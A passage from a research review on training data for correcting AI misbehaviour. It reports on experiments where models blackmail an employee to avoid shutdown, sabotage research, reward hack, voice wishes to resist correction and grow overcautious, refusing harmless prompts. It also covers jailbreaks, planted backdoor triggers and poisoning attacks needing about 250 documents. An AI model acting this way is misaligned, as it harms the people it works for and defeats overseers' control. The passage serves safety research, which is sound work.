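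Only the language-model judge's scores showed a large benefit, and Feuer and colleagues found that these scores depended more on style than on accuracy. The judged score fell by 13% when they changed an important fact in every answer, and by 96% when they made the answers sarcastic but left the facts alone. It was also the only score that did not follow the size of the imitation set. LIMA's plateau also came from a language model's ratings, so it is open to the same doubt.

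The comparison separates the effects of data and objective much less cleanly. Feuer and colleagues varied the imitation data widely but used a single preference dataset for DPO, so they could not show what larger or better preference data would do. The imitation datasets also differed in the kinds of examples they contained, and training on larger ones involved more updates, up to a limit of 10,000.

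Training settings alone could have a large effect. Feuer and colleagues and a group at Princeton each fine-tuned a model on the same UltraChat data, and the models scored 43.6 and 31.4 respectively on a test of instruction-following. That difference is several times larger than any change in instruction-following from DPO in the table.

In the abstract of *MisMo*, the December 2024 workshop version of their study, Feuer and colleagues wrote that imitation training has "a far greater impact" than preference optimisation. In the version published in 2025, they claimed only "a large impact on alignment", which fits the evidence better. The study also measures honesty by world knowledge, so its honesty results are at most evidence about truthfulness.

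### Four safety methods on the same data

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) of Peking University came closer to testing every combination of data and method in *When Do Model Internals Help?*. They applied four safety methods to Qwen2.5-1.5B, using between 100 pairs of answers and a full safety dataset of 63,094 pairs. They repeated this with a filtered set of up to 5,406 pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe answer. Many of the original pairs lack this contrast, so their preferred answers may be unsafe.

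One method is DPO, and the other three steer the model's activations. Two of these add a fixed direction, which Guan and colleagues calculated from the average difference between safe and unsafe answers for one method and from a simple classifier for the other. The third, called Flow, trains a small network to move unsafe activations towards safe ones. The table shows how often a jailbreak that tells the model not to refuse still succeeded. Without any of the methods, the rate was 34.9%.

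| Pairs | DPO, original | DPO, filtered | Flow, original | Flow, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.6% | 33.9% | 36.4% | 31.8% |
| 500 | 33.3% | 28.8% | 33.7% | 27.6% |
| 2,000 | 26.3% | 12.8% | 30.1% | 26.9% |
| 5,000 (5,406 if filtered) | 25.0% | 0.3% | 35.3% | 25.6% |
| 40,000 | 12.2% | – | 36.5% | – |
| 63,094 | 9.9% | – | 35.3% | – |

More data clearly helped DPO, but filtering helped it more. About 2,000 filtered pairs did nearly as well as 40,000 original ones, and all 5,406 filtered pairs did far better than the full original set. Filtering also helped Flow, but adding pairs beyond the first few hundred hardly did. The two methods with a fixed direction stayed between 34.0% and 35.3% whatever the amount or source of data, probably because a hundred or so examples already determine an average direction quite well and more examples only make it more precise.

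The effect of data volume thus depended on the method, as in the example with 17 points of interaction. But in the DPO curve, the amount of training changed along with the amount of data. Guan and colleagues used two passes and batches of 256 pairs throughout, so a run on 100 pairs updated the model only once or twice, compared with about 490 times for a run on the full set. The weak results with 100 pairs may come from too little training as much as from too little data. They don't contradict the finding that a few hundred imitation examples can teach a model to refuse.

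The comparison between filtered and original data is better controlled, because runs with the same number of pairs also had about the same number of updates. Most of these results come from a single run, but a check on Llama 3.1 8B gave a consistent result. The same jailbreak never succeeded after DPO on the filtered pairs, but it succeeded 12.5% of the time after DPO on nearly twelve times as many original pairs.

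Some of the improvement on the smaller model came from extra caution. After DPO on the 5,406 filtered pairs, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 69.2% of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 47.6%. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on these prompts fell slightly, from 10.8% to 8.8%. The Qwen model's protection also weakened after further training on 20,000 ordinary instructions, and the jailbreak's success rate rose from 0.3% to 17.0%.

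### Where the results conflict

The studies disagree less about the amount of data than they appear to. Chen and colleagues found no general link between set size and score among methods that differed in many other ways. Guan and colleagues kept the method fixed and found that DPO improved substantially as the number of filtered pairs rose from 500 to 2,000, a range that overlaps with the sizes of the agents' sets. Improvements to an agent's objective or filter could easily have hidden an effect of that size. Feuer and colleagues studied broad tests, on which a larger dataset can help by covering more tasks, whereas each agent was trying to correct a single failure.

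The results on objectives differ partly because each study changed the objective in a different way. In the meta-analysis, DPO used general comparisons of answer quality, which contain little specific information about matters such as when to refuse. Self-distillation in the sycophancy search used the same question with and without the user's opinion, so its training signal was specific to sycophancy. The small gain from DPO is therefore compatible with the large gain from self-distillation. Guan and colleagues also showed that the choice of method can matter a lot. On the same filtered pairs, DPO nearly eliminated the jailbreak, while two of the steering methods had no effect.

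The sycophancy search and the Claude Opus 4.8 experiment are harder to reconcile, because data alone achieved little in the first but came close to the released model in the second. However, they used different tests and models of very different capability, and the larger model had already had some alignment training. A capable model may need only a few examples to apply what it has already learned, while a 2-billion-parameter model may need an objective that corrects it token by token. Nobody has tested this explanation. Running the four sycophancy conditions on the Claude checkpoint, with several repeats of each, would show whether a better objective still helps a stronger model.

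## Training on reasons, principles and stories

The 2,400 examples that brought an early Claude Opus 4.8 close to the released model show that a small dataset can achieve a lot, but they don't show what the examples need to contain. Developers can't write an example for every situation a model will meet, so the examples have to teach something that carries over to new situations. Several groups have tried adding the reasons for good behaviour to the examples, or training on documents and stories that describe that behaviour.

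### Correct behaviour with and without reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic responded to a failure it calls agentic misalignment. In Anthropic's tests, a model working as an agent, reading emails and using software tools, discovers that it could protect itself or its goal by doing something unethical. In one fictional scenario, the model learns that the employee about to shut it down is having an affair. Models from several companies, including Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed the employee.

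Kutasov and colleagues blame a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. They think that in unfamiliar settings the model relied on what it had learned about AI systems in pretraining, including from science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios much like the tests. They generated about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) and used a language model to keep only those in which the assistant declined the unethical option. This had surprisingly little effect. The model's average rate of misaligned acts fell from 22% to 15% across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

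The researchers then improved the answers by adding instructions to the system prompt while generating them, for example to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception. They removed these instructions before training. The assistant behaved correctly in both sets of transcripts, but in the new ones it was more likely to discuss the ethics of its choice. The best version cut the rate to 3%. The results were similar when they limited the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each, so the number of examples does not explain the improvement.

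Expanding this better dataset from about 30 million to 85 million tokens lowered the rate further, to about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues do not report a run with 85 million tokens of the original transcripts, so it is unclear whether more data could have made up for the missing reasons.

### Advice on someone else's dilemma

Training on close copies of a test can improve the test result without fixing the underlying behaviour. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios close to a blackmail test. The model almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network the automatic defences should be able to affect without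 human approval. Claude explains the risks on both sides and leaves the threshold to the people responsible for the grid.

Claude generated the dataset in six steps:

1. Divide Anthropic's constitution, its description of how Claude should think and behave, into short sections.
2. Invent scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Draft the user's prompt.
4. Review and improve the prompt.
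5. Write an answer, with a system prompt that encourages agreement with the constitution.
6. Reread the conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrite the answer to match it as closely as possible.

| Examples used to train Claude Sonnet 4 | Misaligned acts |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| The AI's own dilemmas, correct behaviour (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| The AI's own dilemmas, with ethical reasoning (about 30 million tokens) | 3% |
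| The AI's own dilemmas, with ethical reasoning (85 million tokens) | 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas (3 million tokens) | 1% |
| Advice, without step 4 | 2% |
| Advice, without step 6 | 19% |

Training on three million tokens of advice to users facing dilemmas worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test, and the resulting model also did better in a broader automated audit. But without a final rewrite of the answers, guided by the constitution, the advice left the model almost as misaligned as before training. Moving the dilemma from the AI to the user was therefore not enough, and most of the improvement came from the quality of the answers. Kutasov and colleagues credit the ethical reasoning in the answers, but the ablation can't confirm this because the rewrite may also have changed the advice itself.

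Google DeepMind researchers followed a similar recipe with Gemini 3 Flash. Their paper, *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, reports that chat examples improved behaviour on all four of its safety tests, each of which differed from the training data in some way. In one, the model acted as therapist to a client with escalating delusions. The team judged from experience, not from a controlled test, that critique and rewriting was the most important step.

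The same team found that individually reasonable examples can together teach a model a bad habit. To encourage the model to check what users wanted, they generated examples in which it asked for clarification of a vague question. The trained model then asked for clarification of everything, even "What is 1+1?". More examples of this kind would have strengthened the habit, because none included a clear question. Google DeepMind now has a language model search each dataset for patterns that occur too often.

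### Documents instead of conversations

Anthropic also taught the constitution through documents. Claude wrote blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about it. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model to predict this text, as in pretraining, then briefly fine-tuned it on ordinary chat. They also tried turning the documents into questions and answers, but the original documents taught the facts of the constitution better, possibly because models acquire most of their knowledge from documents and chat examples mainly teach them how to use it.

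Some of the documents were stories about an AI that acts in line with the constitution. A story can narrate a character's thoughts, so it can show the motives for an action. About 12,000 of the stories (30 million tokens) portrayed an AI with good "mental health", for example one that set boundaries or stayed calm in a difficult conversation. Adding these stories to the other documents cut misaligned acts by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail or the other test scenarios. With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is higher than the 22% above because this is a different test, on a model that had not been through Claude's full training.

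The blackmail rate kept falling as the set of constitution documents grew to 350 million tokens, the largest size tested. The smaller sets were not random samples of the larger ones, so differences in content may explain part of the trend, though Kutasov and colleagues expect that effect to be small.

Kutasov and colleagues then tested whether the improvement survived reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model, three of them trained on constitution documents, and trained all four further on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. Those three kept their advantage, but the tasks reward much the same conduct as the documents describe. The researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack on tasks that encourage it.

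The variety of the reinforcement learning tasks also mattered. Most of the original safety tasks were conversations in which a user made a harmful request, with a short system prompt or none. The researchers added tool descriptions and more complex system prompts to some of these tasks but left the users' messages unchanged. Although the tools were never useful for the request, the model improved faster on the agentic tests than it did with the original tasks alone. The improvement was small, but it required no new user requests.

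### How documents change what fine-tuning teaches

A model trained to prefer cream cheese to Brie might learn to value affordable things, American things, or only certain cheeses. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used this ambiguity to test what training on documents about a model's values adds to fine-tuning. They wrote two specifications of a model's values, one explaining the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by attachment to America. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations.

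The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions. The documents therefore influenced what each copy learned from the cheese conversations. The conversations also strengthened the documents' effect, since copies trained on the documents alone showed these values less strongly.

Li and colleagues then applied the method to agentic misalignment. Their specification explained why an AI should not fight its replacement, drawing partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained the models first on documents about the specification, then on single-turn conversations that followed it. The rate of misaligned acts fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. With fine-tuning alone, on answers that included written reasoning as in deliberative alignment, the rates were 48%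 and 14%.

They also varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000, while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach the same rate. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times fewer if the examples contained only answers, and 10 times fewer if they also contained reasoning. However, with enough reasoning examples, Qwen3-32B reached nearly zero without the documents, so the test was too easy to show whether the documents also lowered the error floor.

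Li and colleagues compared reasons with rules more directly by writing three specifications with the same five rules. One had only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and another divided them into many detailed subrules. The last two were equally long, and all three produced the same amount of training data. Both additions reduced misalignment. Explanations did better on one kind of bad reasoning, in which a model twists its own safety rules to justify a harmful act. For Qwen2.5, the rate of this fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules. For Qwen3, it fell from 6% to zero with explanations and to 2% with subrules. But the subrules also helped models in situations that the fine-tuning had not covered.

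### Stories about AI in the pretraining data

If models learn how an AI behaves from what people write about AI, changing that writing in the training data should change the models' behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. For one version, the researchers filtered out most text about AI. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI acts well in the documents for one version and badly in those for the other.

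The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an aligned and a misaligned action. The researchers based the synthetic documents on 2,671 of them, with thousands of documents for each. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they are the better test of whether the behaviour carries over to situations the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action before any chat training.

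| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The added documents often show an AI considering the wrong action and explaining why it rejects it, while filtered text rarely shows an AI facing such a choice.

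Tice and colleagues then gave every version the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When told in the system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about misaligned AI also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The simple idea that models imitate the AIs described in their training data does not predict this result.

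Training on aligned documents only at the end of pretraining worked nearly as well as training on them throughout, so most of the additional documents brought little benefit. In one run, Tice and colleagues added 500 million tokens of these documents only at the very end. After chat training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on about ten times as many such tokens.

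The method lowered scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points on average. The main limitation is that the test of aligned behaviour had models choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task. The models were also too small for agentic work, and the chat training included no reinforcement learning.

### The same documents in a stronger model

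OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested whether these results would hold in a more realistic training process. The researchers started with three copies of a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' published documents about aligned AI (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number about misaligned AI. The third copy skipped this stage. They then trained all three to reason, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question-answering. They left out safety training so that it would not hide the effect of the documents.

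On the original multiple-choice questions, the copy trained on aligned documents did best and the copy trained on misaligned ones did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the smaller models, partly because all three copies already chose the aligned action much more often. The differences were even smaller on the textbook questions.

The differences mostly disappeared on seven chat tests, one of which used real ChatGPT conversations selected because they tended to elicit deception. On five of the tests, the copy trained on aligned documents and the copy trained on misaligned documents scored about the same. The aligned-document copy did better on a blackmail scenario, and the misaligned-document copy did better on a benchmark of difficult decisions about human wellbeing. Both scored at least as well as the copy trained on neither set. OpenAI suggests that documents of either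 kind might make alignment failures more salient to a model, so that it later learns good behaviour more efficiently. It did not test this explanation.

The average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly on agentic tests for secret rule-breaking and for cheating on impossible coding tasks. The researchers call the experiment preliminary and note that 340 million tokens may have been too few. Still, this is good evidence that a model can improve a lot on the original questions without improving much in realistic use.

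### When more documents made the result worse

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with *Alignment Pretraining*, describes a method meant to contain bad behaviour instead of preventing it. Useful training data may include harmful examples that a developer can't find or remove, and learning from them can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The method aims to confine what the model learns from such examples to a special mode, named with a newly invented token.

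Researchers first trained Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, on 300 million tokens of documents about AIs that misbehave in a "quarantine" mode and act normally outside it. They then fine-tuned it on risky financial, medical and sports advice, with a system prompt placing it in that mode. In tests without this prompt, it gave risky advice 21% of the time. A model given the same fine-tuning and prompts, but not trained on the documents, did so 49% of the time. Average misbehaviour on six other tests was 17% with the documents and 41% without them.

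O'Brien and colleagues then varied the amount of text from 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens. Ten million tokens had little effect. The model trained on 300 million did best, with 26% risky advice and 19% other misbehaviour. At 1.8 billion, the rates were 38% and 26%. The 12-point rise in risky advice is probably more than random variation, because the 300-million-token model scored only 5 points worse on that measure than their earlier model trained on the same amount of text. The 7-point rise in other misbehaviour is less certain. They kept all other settings fixed, so a larger set might do better with different ones.

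They suggest that models find it hard to learn conditions from documents. Every document both describes misbehaviour and limits it to the special mode. If the model learns the description more readily than the limit, beyond some point more documents mostly add examples of an AI behaving badly. They have not tested this explanation, but it fits the finding that the misbehaviour was not fully confined to the mode. Risky advice rose from 21% to 38% when the system prompt described the model as being in "sandbox mode" without using the invented token.

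Inoculation prompting, which takes far fewer resources, did at least as well as the documents after supervised fine-tuning. During the harmful fine-tuning, developers use a system prompt that tells the model to give dangerous advice, and they remove it afterwards. The resulting model gave risky advice less often than the one trained on the documents, and misbehaved in other ways about as often. The documents also had little effect in a 30-billion-parameter model of the same family, and gave mixed results in one with 550 billion.

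### When later training disagrees with the documents

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) measured how easily fine-tuning can override what a model learned from earlier documents. They invented a world in which an AI assigns each trading voyage to one of several competing crews. Some models were trained on documents about assistants that follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about assistants that choose the cheapest crew. All the models were then trained on 8,192 assignments in which following the charter also meant choosing the cheapest crew.

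In later tests where the motives conflicted, a 110-billion-parameter model trained on 190 million tokens about the charter followed it 90% of the time. This agrees with the cheese experiment. When the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones in which the assistant chose the cheapest crew against the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. None of the other 8,028 examples showed which motive to follow. Across models and document sets of different sizes, changing the mix of fine-tuning examples had more effect than changing the amount of text.

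In ordinary conversation, the model still explained and endorsed the charter about as often as before. A developer who only asked it about its values would have missed the change. Similarly, Google DeepMind's early midtrained models could list the desired traits before they reliably showed them.

Baines and colleagues also tested rules that appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tuning. Training on documents about the charter raised compliance with these rules from 19% to 53% in the 110-billion-parameter model, but only from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gains shrank when the documents described the rules without showing an assistant applying them. Part of the benefit therefore came from examples inside the documents, which weakens the case that principles can replace examples.

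Reinforcement learning can also weaken the effect. In another model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Even unrelated training may weaken it. In Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), *Alignment midtraining for animals*, documents that taught compassion for animals lost their advantage after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning.

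In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested training on documents against a stronger opposing pressure. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as a legitimate way to help developers find flaws. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably and defended it in debate. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks with faulty tests, which it could pass only by cheating. If the model had really accepted that such cheating was harmless, learning to cheat should not have made it misbehave elsewhere.

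The model trained on the documents misbehaved more than models that had never read them. Its misalignment scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without them. A system prompt that called the cheating acceptable during training did prevent the wider misbehaviour. In a separate test, documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, and the model adopted those views after learning to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can replace an existing one, such as the link between cheating and being a bad AI.

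### Why the results differ

The type of document probably explains part of the disagreement. Anthropic's documents discuss a whole set of principles and the reasons for them, and its stories describe an AI's thinking in many ordinary situations. The documents OpenAI used each describe an AI choosing between two actions in a scenario written to match a test question. OpenAI says it has still to try data that teach a model its specification and how to reason about following it. The amount of text is a less likely explanation, since OpenAI used 340 million tokens, about as many as Anthropic's largest set and over eight times as many as Li and colleagues used.

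Later training has stronger experimental support as an explanation. The documents worked best when the next stage rewarded or demonstrated the same values, as in Kutasov and colleagues' reinforcement learning and the conversations in *Model Spec Midtraining*. OpenAI then trained its copies on mathematics and code, which rarely required what the documents taught. When later examples contradicted the documents, as in the shipping experiment, a small number of examples were enough to override them. Documents seem to influence what a model learns from ambiguous training more than they determine its later behaviour.

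How much the choice of model matters is harder to judge, because no experiment has used the same documents, later training and tests on models from different developers. Size alone does not explain the pattern. Documents had large effects in models with 6.9 and 32 billion parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues got their best results from the middle of three sizes, the one they had tuned their settings for. A model's starting point also matters, since one that already chooses the aligned action nearly every time has little room to improve.

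The two companies' results differ less than they seem to, because the companies chose different tests. Anthropic's headline figures for training on documents are blackmail rates, and blackmail is also the chat test on which the aligned documents helped OpenAI's model. OpenAI based its conclusion on a much wider set of tests, most of which showed no such benefit. Blackmail scenarios also resemble the stories in the training documents in form, since both place an AI facing temptation in an obviously dramatic plot. OpenAI warns that such documents might improve scores by helping a model recognise that it is being tested, in which case the improvement would not carry over to real use.

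## How many corrective examples models of different sizes need

The experiments so far corrected failures with between a few hundred examples and hundreds of millions of tokens. They used different models, methods and targets, so they don't show how the amount needed changes with model size. Canale measured this for several failures by applying the same correction to models of many sizes.

### Effort, size and budget

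Canale's framework takes one failure, one training method and a fixed target, such as at most 10% false answers. It models the effort needed to reach the target in a model with N parameters as

B(N) = a N^α,

where a sets the general level of effort and α sets how quickly it grows with size. Canale compares this effort with a budget that grows in proportion to N. If α is below 1, correction takes a smaller share of the budget in larger models. If α is 1, the share stays the same. Above 1 the share keeps growing, which Canale calls alignment debt.

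The threshold for α depends on how the correction budget grows with model size. Suppose a developer sets aside a fixed share of pretraining compute for correction. If every model trains on the same number of tokens, this budget grows in proportion to N. If the developer follows Hoffmann and colleagues and increases the data in proportion to model size, the budget grows with N², and correction takes a rising share of it only when α is above 2.

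Effort can be counted in examples or in compute, and the two can move in opposite directions. Each training token costs about 6N operations, so one example costs ten times as much in a model ten times as large. The slope in compute is therefore the slope in examples plus 1. For one failure, Canale measured slopes of −0.52 in examples and 0.48 in compute. A model ten times larger then needs

10^(−0.52) ≈ 0.30 times as many examples and 10^0.48 ≈ 3.0 times as much compute.

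The developer collects fewer examples but uses more compute to train on them. The budget has grown tenfold, so the share spent on correction is only 30% of what it was. If models of every size needed the same number of examples, the slope in compute would be exactly 1.

### The same correction at seven sizes

Canale ran the main experiment on the base versions of Qwen2.5, at seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and registered the design, code and decision rule before scoring any model on the test questions. The experiment covered three visible failures:

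- **False answers.** The model chooses the false option on questions from TruthfulQA. The target was a rate of at most 10%.
- **Risky stated dispositions.** The model says that it would seek power or wealth, protect its own survival or resist correction. The target was at most 5%.
- **Sycophancy.** A fictional user gives an opinion before asking a question, and the model chooses the matching answer. The target was at most 55%, with 50% as the reference level.

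Every question had two options, and Canale compared the model's probabilities for the letters A and B. Training adjusted only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. For the first two failures, the model learned to choose the true or safe option. For sycophancy, it learned to give the answer it had given when the user's opinion was absent, which is similar to the self-distillation that Chen and colleagues' agents used.

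The effort for each run was the number of examples at which the failure rate first met the target and stayed there at the next checkpoint. A checkpoint counted only if the model had lost no more than 2 points on a test of general knowledge. In the sycophancy runs, the share of "A" answers also had to stay between 30% and 70%, so that a model could not pass by always choosing the same letter. Canale trained three copies at each size, except for a single copy at 72 billion parameters.

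| Failure | Slope in compute | Interval | Examples for a model ten times larger | Compute for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | 0.09 times | 0.9 times |
| Risky stated dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | 0.30 times | 3.0 times |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | 0.78 times | 7.8 times |

The intervals are wider than ordinary 95% intervals because they are adjusted for multiple comparisons. Under the registered rule, the number of examples needed to correct a failure counts as growing more slowly than model size only if the whole interval lies below 0.9. False answers and risky dispositions met this condition. The interval for sycophancy extends above 1.1, so the experiment can't show whether that number grows more slowly or more quickly than model size.

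Before correction, the rate of false answers fell with model size, from 53% in the smallest model to 12% in the largest. Risky dispositions stayed between 37% and 48% with no clear trend, while sycophancy rose from 61% to 96%, mostly on political questions. Yet the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models needed only 128 to 256 examples to bring sycophancy down to the target. A model's initial failure rate is therefore a poor guide to how hard the failure is to correct.

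The only registered sycophancy run at 72 billion parameters seemed to contradict this, because it needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples. After seeing the result, Canale trained two more copies, and both reached the target after 128 to 256 examples. Including all three runs lowered the slope to 0.83 (interval 0.52 to 1.15), and the result remained undetermined. The other two failures still have only one run each at this size, so those results could also be unusual.

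Some corrections helped with more than one failure. Training against false answers lowered the rate of risky dispositions by an average of 16 points, and training against risky dispositions lowered the rate of false answers by 14. Training against sycophancy barely changed either. Adding up the effort needed to correct each failure separately could therefore overstate the total.

### Steeper slopes and easier targets

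A single slope does not show how the relationship changes across the range of model sizes. When Canale left out models below 3 billion parameters, the slope in compute rose from −0.05 to 0.18 for false answers and from 0.48 to 0.71 for dispositions. Curved fits gave slopes at 72 billion parameters of about 1.15 for false answers and 0.99 for dispositions, although the first could be anywhere from 0.04 to 2.34. Most of the advantage of size came from the smaller models, and the compute needed for the largest may already grow as fast as model size.

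Canale shows why this could happen when a failure has several causes that differ in how quickly the effort to correct them grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the total effort is

B(N) = N^0.3 + 0.01 N^1.2,

with N in billions of parameters. At 1 billion the second term hardly matters, and the slope is about 0.31. At 100 billion the slope is 0.65, and at 10,000 billion it is 1.18. Someone who fitted a straight line to the small models would conclude that correction keeps getting relatively cheaper, but the second cause eventually dominates. The same applies to the total cost of correcting several unrelated failures, so an average slope can be misleadingly reassuring.

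The result for false answers also depends on the fixed target. The largest model started at 12%, only 2 points above the target, while the smallest started at 53%. Larger models may have needed fewer examples because they had less to correct. To check this, Canale changed the target to half of each model's starting rate. Measured in the same way for both targets, the slope for false answers rose from 0.09 to 0.57, and the result became undetermined. The slope for dispositions fell only from 0.48 to 0.44, so it is the stronger evidence that larger models learn a correction from fewer examples.

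Even that result comes from having models choose between two letters. Some of what a model learns might be how to handle this format, and Canale did not test whether the corrections carried over to answers that models write in their own words. A model that picks the safe option in a questionnaire may also behave differently as an agent, as the experiments on training documents showed. The sycophancy test had 2,000 items, but they were versions of only 55 questions, asked by different fictional users. When Canale accounted for uncertainty from the choice of questions, the interval for sycophancy widened to between 0.30 and 1.49.

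A single author ran the experiment, using one training method for each failure. A different method could change both a and α. Canale counted only the compute used for training. This excludes testing, which took 45% to 71% of the processing time for models of 3 billion parameters and above, and the effort of discovering the failures.

### A second model family and an earlier dataset

Canale repeated two of the measurements on Qwen3 base models, at five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The slopes in compute were −0.53 for false answers and 0.30 for dispositions. Under the registered rule, larger models again needed relatively fewer corrective examples for both failures. The result for false answers also held with the relative target. The result for dispositions depended on the smallest model, which lost too much general knowledge during training to meet the target. Without that model,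 the slope was 0.85, with a plausible range of 0.52 to 1.20. Canale did not repeat the sycophancy measurement because only three of the five models passed an initial competence test.

The replication used the same question format, so the objection about two-choice tests applies to it too. A different kind of evidence comes from small classifiers, which only sort text into categories. Howe and colleagues trained classifiers of eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, to resist attacks that add misleading text to an input. They used adversarial training, which repeatedly attacks a model and trains it on the attacked examples with the correct labels. Canale reanalysed their published data to find how much compute each model needed to reduce the attack success rate to 10% or less.

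On the main task, detecting spam, the compute needed grew with model size N as N^0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. All the models had pretrained on the same amount of text. The compute needed as a share of pretraining compute fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The exponents on three other tasks ranged from 0.35 to 0.49, though one was too uncertain to classify.

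This comparison is less even than the one on Qwen2.5, because the smallest classifier went through 60 rounds of training and the largest through only 5. The difference probably raised the number of corrective examples small models needed and made the slope look flatter. Among the four smallest models, which all had the same number of rounds, the estimated slope was 0.25, but the interval ran from −0.37 to 0.87.

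Howe and colleagues' data also include models trained against a weaker attack that inserts random tokens. When tested against the stronger attack, none of these models reached the 10% target at any point in training, so we can't calculate a slope for them. The attack's lowest success rates were between 15% and 35%. Here the kind of attack used in training mattered more than the amount of training.

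### A response tied to a hidden cue

All the failures so far appear in ordinary tests. A model can also have a backdoor, an unwanted response that it gives only when a particular cue, called a trigger, is present. Canale planted one in the chat versions of Qwen2.5 at five sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models replied with a fixed hostile phrase after the trigger but gave that phrase at most 4% of the time without it, so a test that lacked the trigger would have found little wrong.

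Canale then tried to remove the response by training on harmless requests paired with the model's own normal answers. When half of the requests contained the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough at every size. When none did, the response remained after 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes, and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models still gave it to most requests that contained the trigger. Knowing the trigger therefore helped more than using 16 times as many examples.

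The likely reason is that training without the trigger had almost nothing to correct. The model already answered ordinary requests the way the examples did, and more such examples don't show it what to do when the trigger appears. As in Wei and colleagues' training against sycophancy, the examples have to include the condition that causes the failure.

Canale's setup probably made the planted response harder to remove. The response sat in one frozen adapter, and the correction was trained into a second adapter that could counteract the first but not change it. The experiment also used only one trigger, with one run for each size and condition. It is good evidence that correction takes far fewer examples when the trigger is known, but it doesn't show that hidden behaviour becomes harder to remove as models grow.

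### Diluting bad examples with good ones

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adding clean data from the start helps defend against harmful documents placed in a training set. The added data makes those documents a smaller share of the total. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the study.

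Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with about 20 tokens per parameter, and mixed in documents that taught the models to produce nonsense after a trigger. At every size, 250 of these documents were enough and 100 were not. The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. To separate the effect of clean text from that of model size, the researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of clean text, and found that the number of harmful documents still determined the outcome.

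The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to whether a model learned a planted response. Clean text that came after the harmful documents weakened a planted response, but slowly.

Clean data does reduce other kinds of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage Δ roughly followed

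Δ = C ε^k,

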